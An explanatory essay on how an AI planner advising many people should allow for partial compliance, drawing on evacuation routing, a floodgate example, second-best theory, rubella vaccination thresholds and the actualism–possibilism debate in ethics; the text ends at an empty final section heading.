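# How an AI should plan when people only partly follow its advice

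## What partial compliance is and what makes a plan safe

An AI system that recommends a plan to many people can't make them follow it. Some people follow the whole plan, some follow part of it, some follow it only when it suits them, and some reject it. Compliance (many papers say "adherence") means doing what the adviser recommended. The compliance level, usually written θ, is the probability that people follow a recommendation, or the share of people who do, on a scale from 0 to 1. Partial compliance is an older problem than AI. Doctors face it when patients stop taking their pills, and traffic engineers face it when drivers take a different route because they think it is better.

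Suppose a coastal city asks an AI system to work out who should leave ahead of a hurricane, when, and by which road. Parts of such a system already exist. In *New AI Model Shows How to Evacuate for Fires* (2026), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes its model that finds safe routes out of a burning single-storey building. *Learning and Dynamic Route Recommendation Under Unknown Traveler Compliance and Road Conditions* (Guo, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents a planner that assigns evacuees to roads and revises the assignment every fifteen minutes. In a cruder use of AI, a county emergency manager in Alabama published an inaccurate chatbot-made graphic of where a hurricane's winds might strike, as Bittle (2026) reports in *Would you trust an emergency alert written by AI?*

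The city's recommendation is a message telling a household to leave at two o'clock by the inland road. The action is what the household does, which might be leaving at two by the coast road, leaving the next morning, or staying put. The outcome is how many hours people spend in traffic and how many people are still in the flood zone when the water arrives, and it depends on everyone's actions and the storm. In *Managing Human Agents with Compliance-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, McLaughlin and Sinchaisri model how recommendations affect actions separately from how actions affect outcomes, and assume that advice changes the outcome only through what people do. Separating the two steps helps to diagnose a bad outcome, because a bad plan that people followed and a good plan that they ignored need very different fixes.

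The Texas evacuation before Hurricane Rita in 2005 shows that getting many people to leave does not make an evacuation safe. The Texas Tribune's *Will Another Traffic Nightmare Precede the Next Big Storm?* puts the number who left at more than 3 million, and dozens of them died from heat and accidents before the storm made landfall. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Evacuation Policy* cites reports that the evacuation killed more people than the hurricane did. Local governments had not drawn evacuation zones, according to Public Health Watch (2026), so there was no set order for communities to leave.

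### The baseline and the effective policy

The baseline is what people would do without a recommendation, and it can be very bad. Guo and colleagues simulated part of the highway network of eastern Massachusetts with four groups of 1,053 travellers, whose usual routes all crossed a stretch of road where an incident cut capacity to a fifth. When everyone drove their usual route, total travel time, including penalty hours for anyone still travelling after three hours, averaged about 27,020 hours. Under the best guidance they tested, which travellers were free to decline, it averaged about 3,320 hours. In other settings the baseline is the practice of experienced doctors, which is much harder to beat.

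The effective policy is what people actually do after the advice is given. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022) treats it as a mixture of the recommended plan and the baseline, in proportions set by the compliance level. The planner chooses the recommendation, but the city's outcomes depend on the effective policy.

That mixture rests on the assumption that people who ignore the advice do exactly what they would have done without it, which is sometimes false. A driver told to take the inland road may distrust the message and take the coast road as usual, which is the baseline. But she may also conclude from the message that the roads are dangerous and stay at home, which is neither the plan nor the baseline. Ma, Bastianello and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Recommendations under Imperfect Human Compliance with Record-Level Differential Privacy*,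 allow for this by giving each recommendation its own probability distribution over the actions that might follow it. Their version is more realistic, but the planner has to learn much more about people before using it.

### Why people depart from the plan

Random lapses are the mildest kind of non-compliance. Someone sleeps through an alert or misses a turn, for reasons unrelated to what is at stake. Across a large population, lapses occur at a fairly steady rate, which a planner can estimate and allow for.

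Selective compliance means following advice in some cases and not in others, in a pattern that affects the result. The standard example comes from Virginia, where the state gave judges an algorithmic risk score to guide sentencing. *Rethinking Algorithmic Fairness for Human-AI Collaboration* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2023) describes what the economists Stevenson and Doleac found afterwards. There was no detectable improvement in public safety or fall in incarceration, and racial disparities grew in the courts where the score seemed to have the most influence. Judges were more likely to be lenient with a white defendant who had a high score than with a Black defendant who had the same score. The judges' average compliance rate would not have revealed this, because the harm depended on which recommendations they set aside.

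In *Wildfire Evacuation Analysis Using Facebook Data*, Jiang, Lovreglio and colleagues (2026) found that during the Palisades and Eaton fires in Los Angeles in January 2025, people complied less and delayed longer where evacuation orders came late or at night. They also flagged map squares where the damage rate exceeded the share of people who had left. Non-compliance does far more harm when it is concentrated in such places than when the same amount is spread evenly over the city.

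Strategic compliance means that people follow advice only when it serves their own interest, given what they expect others to do. For example, a driver told to take a longer road to keep the main road clear may realize that the main road will be clear and take it instead. Her choice depends on the plan, so a planner can't estimate compliance once and treat it as fixed.

Refusal is declining to take part, whatever the plan recommends. *Characterizing and Predicting Wildfire Evacuation Behavior* (2026) notes that some residents stay to defend their homes against wildfire, particularly where evacuation orders are advisory. A better route or an earlier departure slot does not help someone who has decided to stay.

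Different reasons for not following advice can look identical from the outside. A household still at home at midnight may have missed the evacuation message, judged this particular order unnecessary, chosen to wait for the traffic to thin, or decided long ago never to leave. A louder alert helps in the first case but probably does little in the others.

### Compliers, always-takers, never-takers and defiers

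Researchers who run randomised trials classify people by what they would do under each possible assignment, regardless of motive. Athey and Imbens (2016), in *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments*, credit the general framework to work by Angrist, Imbens and Rubin in the 1990s. In the case of an evacuation order, a complier leaves if ordered to and otherwise stays. An always-taker leaves either way, a never-taker stays either way, and a defier stays if ordered to leave and otherwise leaves.

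Nobody can tell which type a particular person is, because each person receives only one assignment. A family that left after an order could be compliers or always-takers. With random assignment, though, researchers can work out what share of people belongs to each type. EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About the Local Average Treatment Effect*, a guide for people who run field experiments, gives an example. In the group offered a treatment, 10% do not take it, so they are never-takers. In the group not offered it, 10% take it anyway, so they are always-takers. Randomisation makes the two groups alike, so the remaining 80% are compliers. The calculation works only if there are no defiers, which trial researchers usually assume.

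A raw compliance figure can make a plan look more effective than it is, because it includes always-takers. *Constructing Evacuation Evolution Patterns and Decisions Using Mobile Device Location Data* (2021) used phone records to follow Floridians through Hurricane Irma in 2017. About 58% of people under mandatory orders left home, and so did about 33% of people under no order. If Florida had assigned orders at random, those numbers would imply 33% always-takers, 42% never-takers and 25% compliers. But officials order evacuations in the places they think are most exposed, where more people would have left anyway, so 25% is more likely too high than too low. Either way, more than half of the people who left under an order would have left without it. The compliance rate that Jiang and colleagues report for Los Angeles has the same limitation, since it counts everyone who left.

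The scheme also assumes that a person's response depends only on the recommendation they received. That is usually reasonable for a pill in a drug trial, but it often fails in a crowd because strategic compliers change type with the circumstances. The same driver accepts a detour when few others have been sent that way and rejects it when everyone has. Defiers also become easier to imagine, since a driver who learns that an app is sending the whole town down the back road has a good reason to take the highway.

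### Planning over time and planning for a crowd

The Markov decision process is the standard model for decisions made over time. It consists of states (how things stand), actions, transitions (the probability of each next state, given the current state and action) and rewards. A policy is a rule that picks an action, or a probability for each action, in every state.

Suppose a large city has one bridge, which is either clear or jammed. Each hour that the bridge is clear, the planner can release one district or two. Releasing one never causes a jam. Releasing two gets twice as many people out that hour but jams the bridge half the time. A jam lasts three hours on average, and nobody can cross until it clears. Over the long run, always releasing two averages 0.8 districts an hour, while always releasing one averages 1. In a small test case where everyone obeyed, Guo and colleagues found that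 a rule optimising only for the current period led to 444 hours of travel, while the best schedule needed 122. In such a model, partial compliance changes the effective policy, which is what people actually do. If part of a district that should wait sets off early, the bridge can jam even under a plan designed never to jam it.

To plan for a crowd, the planner also needs the idea of a game, in which each person's best choice depends on what the others choose. An equilibrium is a set of choices from which nobody gains by switching alone. Suppose 1,000 cars must leave a town by two roads. The back road always takes 60 minutes. The highway takes 20 minutes when empty and three seconds more for every car on it. Left to themselves, drivers fill the highway until it carries 800 cars and also takes 60 minutes. This is the equilibrium, because no driver can then save time by changing roads. A planner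 that could steer the cars directly would put 400 on the highway, where the trip would take 40 minutes, and 600 on the back road. The average trip would fall from 60 minutes to 52. Traffic researchers call this split the system optimum.

If the planner can only advise, the 600 drivers on the back road are free to leave it, and each can see that the highway is 20 minutes faster. If they all switch whenever doing so saves them time, 400 of them will move to the highway and the town's traffic will return to its original pattern.

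The two patterns differ because of an externality, a harm or benefit to other people from one person's choice. With 400 cars on the highway, another driver who switches to it saves herself about 20 minutes and delays each of the 400 others by three seconds, or 20 minutes in total. With 800 cars, she saves nothing and delays the others by 40 minutes in total.

Externalities make advising very many people different in kind from advising one. A navigation app helps a driver by telling them about a quiet side street, but if it tells every driver, the street fills with traffic. McLaughlin and Sinchaisri point out that recommendations that are each locally optimal can therefore harm the whole system, and that the amount of harm depends on how many people comply and how compliance is spread among them.

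When one adviser serves many towns, its mistakes can also affect all of them at once. If a thousand towns each have their own adviser, and each adviser is wrong about one storm season in a hundred, about ten towns get a bad plan in a typical season, and their neighbours can help. If the towns all share one adviser with the same error rate, ninety-nine seasons out of a hundred go smoothly, and in the remaining one all thousand towns get a bad plan. The average number of bad plans is the same in both cases, but the shared adviser's bad season has about a hundred times as many as a typical season with separate advisers.

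### Three meanings of "safe"

The weakest common meaning of "safe" is that a plan does better than the baseline on average. Machine-learning researchers call the search for such plans safe policy improvement. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) recommends adopting a new policy only if one can certify, with high probability, that it outperforms the baseline. This standard is sensible but low, because an average can hide a rare catastrophe, like the shared adviser's bad season, or a group that loses while everyone else gains. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add that such guarantees assume the baseline is safe and set no minimum for the result. For advice, a certificate for the recommended policy applies only if people carry it out as written, so it does not cover the effective policy that results when they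 partly comply.

A more demanding meaning of "safe" is that the outcome is never worse than the baseline under any pattern of compliance in a stated range. For the city, this would mean that whichever districts ignore the order, no more people are in the flood zone at landfall than if the city had issued no order. Ge and colleagues define a version for fairness, called compliance-robust, in which decisions are never less fair than the human's own were, whichever of the algorithm's recommendations the human follows. Their definition covers every pattern of compliance, including a hostile one. A planner with good reason to expect at least 60% compliance everywhere could use a narrower range, which would leave more plans to choose from. The planner also needs to state which outcome is being measured, since a plan that never raises the number of people in the flood zone might still raise the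 number of deaths on the road.

The strictest meaning of "safe" sets a fixed limit on the worst loss, whatever the baseline was. Galesloot and colleagues allow an action only if the worst-case chance of then reaching the goal without entering an unsafe state is at or above a chosen threshold. The city might require that the chance of anyone being on the coastal bridge when the surge arrives stay under one in a thousand.

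The order from weak to strong is only rough, because a plan can keep within a generous limit and still do worse than leaving people alone. A planner that cares about both the limit and doing no worse than the baseline has to check each. If compliance can fall to zero, the effective policy can be the baseline itself, so no recommendation can guarantee a limit that the baseline breaks. Ge and colleagues make a similar point about fairness. A decision-maker who ignores all advice keeps whatever unfairness was there before, so a designer can at most demand that the advice not add to it. If a city's people would crowd onto the coastal bridge without advice, the city cannot get its one-in-a-thousand guarantee from messages alone and would have to close the bridge.

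## Why a good plan that is half followed can be worse than no plan

Suppose a canal runs through the coastal city and opens to the sea at both ends. Each end has a floodgate with its own owner, and the city's AI planner recommends that both owners close their gates before the storm. Closing a gate costs its owner $1 million in lost shipping. Closing both prevents $3 million in flood damage, but closing only one prevents none because the water comes in at the other end. Compared with leaving both gates open, closing both therefore yields a net gain of $1 million, while closing only one yields a net loss of $1 million.

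If each owner complies with probability θ, independently of the other, both gates close with probability θ² and the expected cost is 2θ. The plan's expected value is 3θ² − 2θ, which is negative whenever θ is above zero and below 2/3. It is lowest at θ = 1/3, where the city loses 1/3 on average. A plan's compliance curve plots its outcome against the compliance level, and its break-even compliance is the level above which it does better than the baseline, here 2/3. When compliance is below 1/3, raising it towards 1/3 increases the expected loss. For example, a publicity drive that raised compliance from 10% to 30% would increase the expected loss from 0.17 to 0.33.

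The result changes if one company owns both gates and either closes both or leaves both open. The plan is then worth θ, which is never negative. In general, its value is three times the probability that both gates close, minus 2θ, so the average compliance rate alone does not determine whether the plan helps. At 60% compliance, the plan is worth +0.6 if the owners always act together and −0.12 if they act independently. If both gates close as rarely as 60% compliance allows, which is 20% of the time, the plan is worth −0.6.

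A planner that can't make the owners more likely to comply can sometimes make their compliance more correlated. It could ask each owner to close their gate only after the other has committed to closing. If both keep their word, one gate is never closed alone, and the plan is worth θ², which is less than a single owner would achieve but never below zero.

Adding parts makes a plan more fragile. Suppose each of ten gates costs 1 to close, and closing all ten saves 15 but closing fewer saves nothing. The ratio of benefit to cost is the same as before, but if the owners decide independently, the break-even compliance rate rises from 67% to about 96%. At 90% compliance, which most public agencies would consider very good, the plan loses 3.8 on average. An AI planner that can schedule thousands of people to the minute has more chances to write a plan like this than a human emergency manager does.

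A half-followed plan can be worse than no plan because its parts depend on each other. If each part helps whether or not people follow the others, the plan can't do harm at any level of compliance. Parts can also depend on each other over time, as when an early step helps only if people take a later one.

### The theory of the second best

*The General Theory of Second Best* (Lipsey and Lancaster, 1973, a reprint of their 1956 article) takes the phrase "second best" from the economist James Meade. Meade had worked through several problems of this kind one at a time, and Lipsey and Lancaster looked for a general result. They wrote about an economy, but the mathematics also applies to a set of instructions.

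A planner chooses quantities x₁, …, xₙ to maximize an objective F, subject to a resource limit Φ = 0. At the best point, Fᵢ/Fₙ = Φᵢ/Φₙ for every i, where Fᵢ and Φᵢ are the rates at which F and Φ change with xᵢ. This means the rate at which society is willing to trade one good for another equals the rate at which it can produce one instead of the other.

Now add a constraint that breaks this condition for x₁. Something the planner can't remove, such as a monopoly, forces F₁/Fₙ = k·Φ₁/Φₙ, with k fixed at some number other than 1. At the best point still within reach, the condition for each other quantity becomes

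Fᵢ = λΦᵢ + μ(Qᵢ − kRᵢ).

Here λ is the value of extra resources, and μ measures how much the new constraint worsens the best achievable result. Qᵢ and Rᵢ are how much a small change in xᵢ moves the ratios F₁/Fₙ and Φ₁/Φₙ. Without the new constraint, μ is zero and the old conditions return. With it, the condition for each quantity has an extra term for that quantity's effect on the broken condition. The theorem is that the planner could still meet the old conditions for the other quantities, but in general should not.

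For a planner that gives advice, a person who sticks to the baseline plays the role of the added constraint. Let x and y be how far two districts follow their instructions, from 0 (the baseline) to 1 (the full plan), and let the outcome be

V = −(1 − x)² − (1 − y)² + 2c(1 − x)(1 − y).

Each district's shortfall does harm, and c (between −1 and 1) measures how much the two shortfalls offset each other. The best outcome, V = 0, occurs when both districts comply. If the first district ignores the plan, x stays at 0 and the second district's best choice is y = 1 − c.

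With c = 0.8, the second district should go only a fifth of the way. If it complies fully, V is −1, compared with −0.4 under no plan. In this example, a half-followed plan is worse than no plan whenever c is above one half. If c is negative, the second district should do more than originally planned to make up for the first.

The standard reply to the theorem is that planners can still improve weakly linked sectors one at a time, and the same example shows why. If the second district follows the original plan regardless of what the first does, the loss compared with its best choice is c². That loss is 0.64 when the link is strong (c = 0.8) but 0.01 when it is weak (c = 0.1), which is too small to measure in practice. A backup generator for the hospital is useful whoever evacuates and whichever road they take, so the city can install it without solving the traffic problem first.

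When the parts of a system are strongly linked, even a small reform that looks sensible can do harm. In *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory*, Lipsey (2012) describes an economy with three goods that count equally. The first has no tax, the second has a 10% tax that the government can't remove, and the government controls the tax on the third. The best tax on the third good would be zero if the second were untaxed, but here it is 4.6%, because the fixed tax drives shoppers away from the second good and a small tax on the third drives some of them back. If the third good already carries a tax of up to 9.6%, abolishing that tax makes people worse off.

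The economist Yew-Kwang Ng argued that a policymaker who doesn't know which way the interactions shift the best policy should follow the ideal rule anyway. He assumed that welfare falls faster and faster as a policy moves away from its best setting. Departing from the ideal rule without knowing the right direction is then as likely to help as to hurt, but the possible harm is bigger than the possible gain. Lipsey replies that the same reasoning applies from any starting point, so it supports leaving policy wherever it is rather than moving it to the ideal rule. He also doubts Ng's assumption. Even an enormous tax on peanuts can't drive a whole economy's welfare to zero, so at some point the losses must level off.

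Lipsey's objections look right. Not knowing how people's actions interact doesn't justify recommending the ideal plan, nor does it justify recommending nothing as a general rule. The theorem means that a half-followed plan isn't guaranteed to help, but it doesn't make harm likely. Whether a particular half-followed plan does harm depends on facts about that plan.

### How a vaccine can move a disease into adulthood

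Rubella vaccination is a real plan that can leave people worse off than no plan when only some of them follow it. Rubella is usually a mild childhood illness, but a woman who catches it early in pregnancy may miscarry or have a baby with congenital rubella syndrome, which can include deafness, cataracts, heart defects and developmental delay. According to *Report from the World Health Organization's immunization and vaccines-related implementation research advisory* (Lambach, Silal and colleagues, 2024), infection in the first eight to ten weeks can cause multiple abnormalities in 90% of cases. One dose of the vaccine is about 95% effective and gives long-term protection.

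The plan is to vaccinate all children at around age one, and coverage, the share who get the vaccine, corresponds to the compliance level. Coverage is often low because a clinic had no vaccine or staff, so parents aren't always the ones who fail to comply. Without a vaccine, rubella circulates so freely that most girls catch it and become immune long before they could become pregnant. When some children are vaccinated, the virus circulates less, so those who missed the vaccine are more likely to escape infection in childhood and catch the virus as adults.

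A stylised model shows the size of the effect. Let R0 be the number of people whom one case infects when nobody is immune, L the average lifespan, and p the share of children vaccinated at birth with a perfect vaccine. Once the disease has settled into its long-run pattern, the yearly rate at which a susceptible person catches it, known as the force of infection, is roughly

h = (R0(1 − p) − 1)/L.

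An unvaccinated person is still uninfected at age a with probability e^(−ah). Infections between the ages of 20 and 40 are therefore proportional to (1 − p)(e^(−20h) − e^(−40h)). With R0 = 7 and L = 60 years, the results for every 1,000 women are:

| Coverage | Force of infection (per year) | Still susceptible at 20 | Infected between 20 and 40 | Change from no vaccination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
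| 0% | 0.100 | 135 | 117 | – |
| 30% | 0.065 | 191 | 139 | +19% |
| 53% | 0.038 | 219 | 117 | about 0 |
| 70% | 0.018 | 208 | 64 | −45% |

At 30% coverage, close to the worst point on the curve, total infections fall by about a third, but infections in the main childbearing ages rise by about a fifth. A health ministry that counted only total cases would report a success. At 70% coverage, more women reach the age of 20 without immunity than before the vaccine existed, but so little virus is left that far fewer of them catch it.

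The break-even point of 53% is close to epidemiologists' estimates from fuller models. *Modelling to inform rubella vaccine introduction* (Ferrari, Vynnycky and Winter) traces the mathematics to Knox's work in the early 1980s and gives Anderson and May's 1983 estimate for England as 55%. Researchers call the rise the paradoxical effect.

The harm also arrives late. The stylised model describes only the long run. In the first years after a vaccine is introduced, infections drop at all ages because fewer children are infectious. In the models that Lambach and colleagues review, any increase starts about ten years after introduction, when enough unprotected people have grown up. A five-year trial of a programme with poor coverage would therefore show the early drop in infections and miss any later increase.

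### Greece in 1993

This seems to have happened in Greece. *Increase in congenital rubella occurrence after immunisation in Greece* (Panagiotopoulos, Antoniadou and Valassi-Adam, 1999) reports that a combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine went on sale there around 1975, and private doctors began giving it to small children. The government had no policy for reaching high coverage and only a limited programme for adolescent girls. Coverage stayed below 50% throughout the 1980s. Among pregnant women studied in Athens, the share with no immunity to rubella rose from 12% in the early 1970s to 36% by 1990–91.

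A large rubella epidemic followed in 1993. The average patient at the health services studied around Athens was 17 years old, compared with an estimated average age at infection of 8.5 in the early 1960s. Doctors confirmed 25 cases of congenital rubella among that year's births, or 24.6 per 100,000 live births, and at least seven of the babies died.

The evidence for the shift in age is good, but the evidence that vaccination increased the total harm is weaker. Greece had no proper surveillance for congenital rubella, so earlier cases may have gone unrecorded. Panagiotopoulos and colleagues think it unlikely that an earlier epidemic of this size could have passed without anyone writing about it, which is reasonable but not conclusive. Lambach and colleagues put pre-vaccine rates elsewhere at 10 to 20 cases per 100,000 births in ordinary years and 80 to 400 during epidemics. The Greek count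 covers only severe, confirmed cases, probably fewer than half of the total, but even doubled it would be low for an epidemic year.

*Balancing Evidence and Uncertainty when Considering Rubella Vaccine Introduction* (Lessler and Metcalf, 2013) suggests that Greece and Costa Rica, the other suspected case, each had one terrible year within a long-run decline. If so, partial vaccination did less harm over the decades than no vaccination would have done, and whether the plan failed depends on the period over which the cases are counted. That is no comfort to the families of 1993, and a health system also has to cope with cases when they occur.

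### The 80% rule

From 2000 the World Health Organization (WHO) advised countries to introduce the rubella vaccine only if they could reach 80% coverage. Measles coverage served as the test because clinics give the two vaccines in the same injection. In 2010 WHO's advisers agreed to count coverage in mass campaigns as well as in routine visits, and in 2020 they kept the 80% rule. *Estimated Current and Future Congenital Rubella Syndrome Incidence*, by Lebo, Vynnycky and colleagues, explains that the rule was meant to keep countries out of the range where transmission falls but does not stop.

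The case for the 80% rule depends heavily on R0. In the stylised model, break-even coverage is about 85% when R0 is 12, 65% when it is 8, and 35% when it is 6. When R0 is 3, any coverage reduces infections among women of childbearing age. According to VIMC (2024), a consortium of vaccine modellers, the 80% rule assumed an R0 above 8. Early estimates of 16 in the Gambia and 11 in Ethiopia had made such values look plausible for poor countries.

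The birth rate matters too, because each new baby is another person the virus can infect. In a growing population, the birth rate replaces 1/L in the formula for the force of infection. With R0 = 5, break-even coverage is about 6% at the birth rate implied by a 60-year lifespan (17 per 1,000 people a year) and about 69% at 33 per 1,000. A single coverage threshold for the whole world would therefore be too strict in some places and could be too lax in others.

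In 2013, Lessler and Metcalf estimated a median R0 of 5.2 for Africa and concluded that the 80% rule was about right. They judged that Somalia, with a high birth rate and 46% measles coverage, would run some risk even with aggressive campaigns. They estimated R0 from the ages of rubella patients whom doctors had found while looking for measles, and warned that this could make patients seem younger, and R0 higher, than they were. Later studies using blood tests for immunity put R0 below 5 in most African and Asian settings, typically between 2 and 3. The bias they warned about probably explains part of the difference.

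In September 2024 WHO's advisers dropped the condition and recommended the vaccine for every country. *Meeting of the Strategic Advisory Group of Experts on Immunization, September 2024* (2024) calls the threshold "overly conservative" and describes it as a barrier to reducing an existing burden because of a theoretical risk. The advisers had also seen that the risk without vaccination was rising. As birth rates fall, the virus spreads more slowly and more girls reach adulthood without having been infected. Ferrari and colleagues estimate that without vaccination each 10% fall in the birth rate raises the rate of congenital rubella by around 10%. The risk therefore grew in countries that were waiting until it was safe to start.

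The advisers kept WHO's other safeguards. These include a required campaign at the outset to vaccinate all children up to the age of 14, which protects many of the girls who would otherwise grow up without immunity, and follow-up campaigns until routine coverage reaches 90%. Ferrari and colleagues ran two independent models for the 19 countries that still lacked the vaccine at the start of 2024. With both kinds of campaign, even at 60% coverage, congenital cases never rose above the no-vaccine level in any country in any year. With routine vaccination alone, the same was true in 13 of the 19. In every scenario, all 19 had fewer congenital cases over 30 years than they would have had without the vaccine.

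The harmful range had shrunk but not disappeared. In the other six countries, at least one model projected some years worse than no vaccination if there were no campaigns. National averages can also hide the problem. A study of Nigeria that Lambach and colleagues review found that the coverage needed to avoid an increase ranged from 0% in some states to 76% in others. With routine vaccination alone, the country as a whole was projected to benefit, but 13 states were projected to have an eventual increase. South Africa introduced the vaccine in 2024, and its national advisory group on immunisation, NAGI (2026), has recommended a catch-up dose through the school health programme for nine years to prevent a paradoxical rise.

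### The cost of too much caution

The 80% rule prevented cases that would have been easy to blame on a vaccine programme, but it allowed others that were much harder to notice because they looked like the normal level of a disease that had always been there. Lebo and colleagues estimate that 24,000 babies were born with congenital rubella in 2019 in the 19 countries without the vaccine, three-quarters of the world total. They project about 1.03 million cases in those countries from 2025 to 2055 with no vaccine, and fewer than 60,000 if all of them introduce it with vaccination campaigns, a difference of about 986,000 children.

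The rule can't fairly be blamed for all 986,000 projected cases. By the end of 2023, nine of the 19 countries had met the 80% condition and still had not introduced the vaccine, and many of the 19 were poor or at war. The projection also assumes that every country starts in 2025 and keeps its campaigns going for three decades. But even a modest share of 986,000 would far exceed the 25 confirmed cases in Greece.

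In 2024, 179 of 194 countries used the rubella vaccine, up from 132 in 2012, and global coverage was 73%, up from 39%, according to *Progress Toward Rubella and Congenital Rubella Syndrome Elimination* (Dahlke, Dautel and colleagues, 2026). The paper's modelled number of congenital cases fell over the same period from about 101,000 a year to 27,000. Fifteen countries, with about 21 million infants between one and two years old, still had not introduced the vaccine in 2024. Two of the largest, Nigeria and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, were due to do so during 2025 and 2026.

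The stylised model suggests why erring on the side of caution did so much harm. Where the virus spreads very easily, nearly everyone catches it in childhood, so there are few adult infections for a bad programme to add to. Where it spreads slowly, many women are already catching it as adults, and even a mediocre programme protects most of them. Suppose a planner expects 50% coverage and doesn't know whether R0 is 3 or 8. Vaccinating raises infections between the ages of 20 and 40 from 88 to 116 per 1,000 women if R0 is 8, but cuts them from 250 to 65 if it is 3.

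A planner that wants the fewest expected infections should withhold the vaccine only if it is at least 87% sure that R0 is 8. A planner that refuses any risk of doing worse than the baseline would withhold it on even a slight suspicion that R0 is 8. If R0 turned out to be 3, 185 women in every thousand would catch rubella as adults when the vaccine could have prevented it.

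## Whether to recommend the ideal plan or the best plan people will follow

Under its old 80% rule, WHO recommended rubella vaccination only to countries it expected to reach 80% coverage. Many countries that seemed likely to fall short would have done best to vaccinate and reach 80%, but WHO advised them not to start because it doubted they would get there.

Philosophers disagree about whether someone's predicted failure to follow the ideal plan changes what that person ought to do. Political philosophers have debated this question about whole societies, and moral philosophers about individuals.

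### Strict and partial compliance

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls divided the study of justice into two parts. Ideal theory covers the principles that would govern a perfectly just society. It assumes strict compliance, meaning that everyone acts justly and does their part to uphold just institutions (*Ideal and nonideal theory*, 2015). Partial compliance theory is about what to do when some people don't comply, and it includes the study of punishment and civil disobedience. Rawls spent most of the book on ideal theory. According to *Why Strict Compliance?* (May, 2021), he also gave it priority because he thought the rest of the theory depended on it.

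Critics object that ideal theory doesn't help where people need it. The economist Amartya Sen argues that we should choose institutions for the behaviour we can expect, and that knowing which ones would suit perfectly just people doesn't help us choose. Defenders reply that reformers need a target, but Lipsey and Lancaster's theorem weakens this reply by showing that a step towards the target can make things worse. *Constructivism, Strict Compliance, and Realistic Utopianism* takes a middle position, keeping ideal theory but dropping the assumption that everyone complies.

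*Precis of Utopophobia* (Estlund 2020) defends very high standards of justice. Estlund argues that people may be able to meet a standard even if they never will, just as he could easily dance like a chicken during a lecture but never will. Lacking the will to meet it doesn't excuse them either. A man who is too selfish to stop dumping his rubbish still ought to stop, even if everyone else were just as selfish.

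But Estlund is writing about what justice requires, and says he isn't defending practical proposals. Suppose justice requires a society to build certain institutions and comply with them, but the society would not comply. He suggests that it then arguably ought not to build them. He calls this second requirement concessive, because it is a concession to the fact that someone will do wrong, and it no longer applies if the wrongdoing stops. So even a firm defender of ideal theory can accept a planner that recommends less than the ideal.

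### Professor Procrastinate

Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter's "Oughts, Options, and Actualism" (1986) gives the standard example for a single person, adapted from an earlier case by Holly Smith. Professor Procrastinate is invited to review a book. He is the best person for the job and has the time. But if he accepted, he would keep putting off the review and never write it, even though he could. Suppose his review would be worth 10, a review by the next person on the list 6, and no review 0. Should he accept?

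Actualists say no, because accepting would actually lead to an outcome worth 0, while declining would lead to one worth 6. Possibilists say yes, because accepting is part of the best course of action open to him. The two sides can agree on everything he is able to do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019), they disagree about which of those things count as relevant options when judging his choice today.

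Actualism seems to excuse him too easily, since he escapes a duty just by being someone who wouldn't fulfil it. The encyclopedia also gives a much more extreme case. A murderer will kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today. He could kill nobody on either day, yet actualists have to say he ought to kill one person today.

Possibilism has the opposite problem. If Procrastinate accepts the invitation, as possibilists say he should, he brings about the worst outcome, and their verdict stays the same however terrible that outcome is. Possibilists answer that he has an unconditional duty to accept and write the review, and perhaps also a conditional duty to decline, given that he won't write it. This is a fair answer, but the conditional duty is the one he needs to hear about before he replies.

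Jackson and Pargetter, who were actualists, thought that what Procrastinate ought to do depends on which options are being compared. He ought to decline if the options are accepting and declining, and he ought to accept and write the review if the options are complete courses of action. He can't do both, but they argued that he can still do everything he ought to do. If he accepted and wrote the review, it would no longer be true that accepting leads to no review, so he would no longer have a duty to decline.

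*Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009) points out that this solution runs into difficulty when the prediction is only a probability. If Procrastinate is 95% likely not to write the review, accepting is a bad bet even if he ends up writing it. The post concludes that he ought to decline, although it would be good if he wrongly accepted and then wrote the review. This is the version that matters for advice, because a planner's predictions are nearly always probabilities. If he writes the review with probability q, accepting is worth 10q on average, which is better than declining when q is above 0.6, his break-even compliance level. *Probabilism* (2023) develops a theory for cases like this, in which a person's later choices are still open, and argues that it reconciles the intuitions on both sides.

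Securitists, such as Douglas Portmore, focus on what Procrastinate can ensure now. If a firm decision today would get the review written, he ought to accept and make that decision. If no decision today would do that, he should decline, treating his later self as he would another person. Critics reply that this still excuses people with strong enough bad habits. Timmerman and Cohen (2016), in *Moral Obligations*, replace the single "ought" with two, which lets them keep what is attractive in both views.

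The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports no consensus between actualism and possibilism, and the debate has since spread to other questions. *Actualism and Joint Harm* (Thieme, 2025) argues that the leading accounts of what it means to harm someone are actualist, and that possibilism avoids several objections to them.

### When the adviser is someone else

Much of the difficulty arises because Procrastinate is predicting his own failure. When he says "I wouldn't write it anyway", it sounds like an excuse because he could change that. The journal's editor can make the same prediction without making an excuse. A city's planner is usually in the editor's position. It can't make people leave, so it has to treat the number of households that will ignore an evacuation order as a fact, like the height of the storm surge.

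Actualists and possibilists can then agree about what the adviser should do. Possibilists think everyone should do the best they can, and the best a friend of Procrastinate's can do is get him to decline. The possibilist Fred Feldman accepts the odd consequence that the friend should tell Procrastinate he ought to decline, even though this is false. Feldman compares this to dealing with a child who always does the opposite of what adults tell him. If hundreds of lives depend on the child turning right, nobody should tell him to turn right.

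The planner isn't always in the editor's position, however. A health ministry that holds back the rubella vaccine because it expects its own clinics to run out of doses is making Procrastinate's excuse. So is a city that expects people without cars to stay behind and sends no buses. A planner should take non-compliance as given only where neither it nor the people it works for could reasonably put it right. (Putting pressure on people to comply has dangers of its own.)

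A planner can also go wrong by allowing for only one failure at a time. In another of Smith's examples, Jones is driving through a tunnel behind a slow truck. She is about to change lanes, which is illegal there, and she won't speed up. Given that she will change lanes, she should speed up, because that disrupts traffic less. Given that she won't speed up, she should stay in her lane. But if she follows both pieces of advice, she hits the truck. Smith's remedy is to compare whole combinations of actions, and the best one here is to stay in lane without speeding up. A planner that writes each district's instructions on the assumption that every other district will behave as predicted can make the same mistake.

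### Objections to planning for non-compliance

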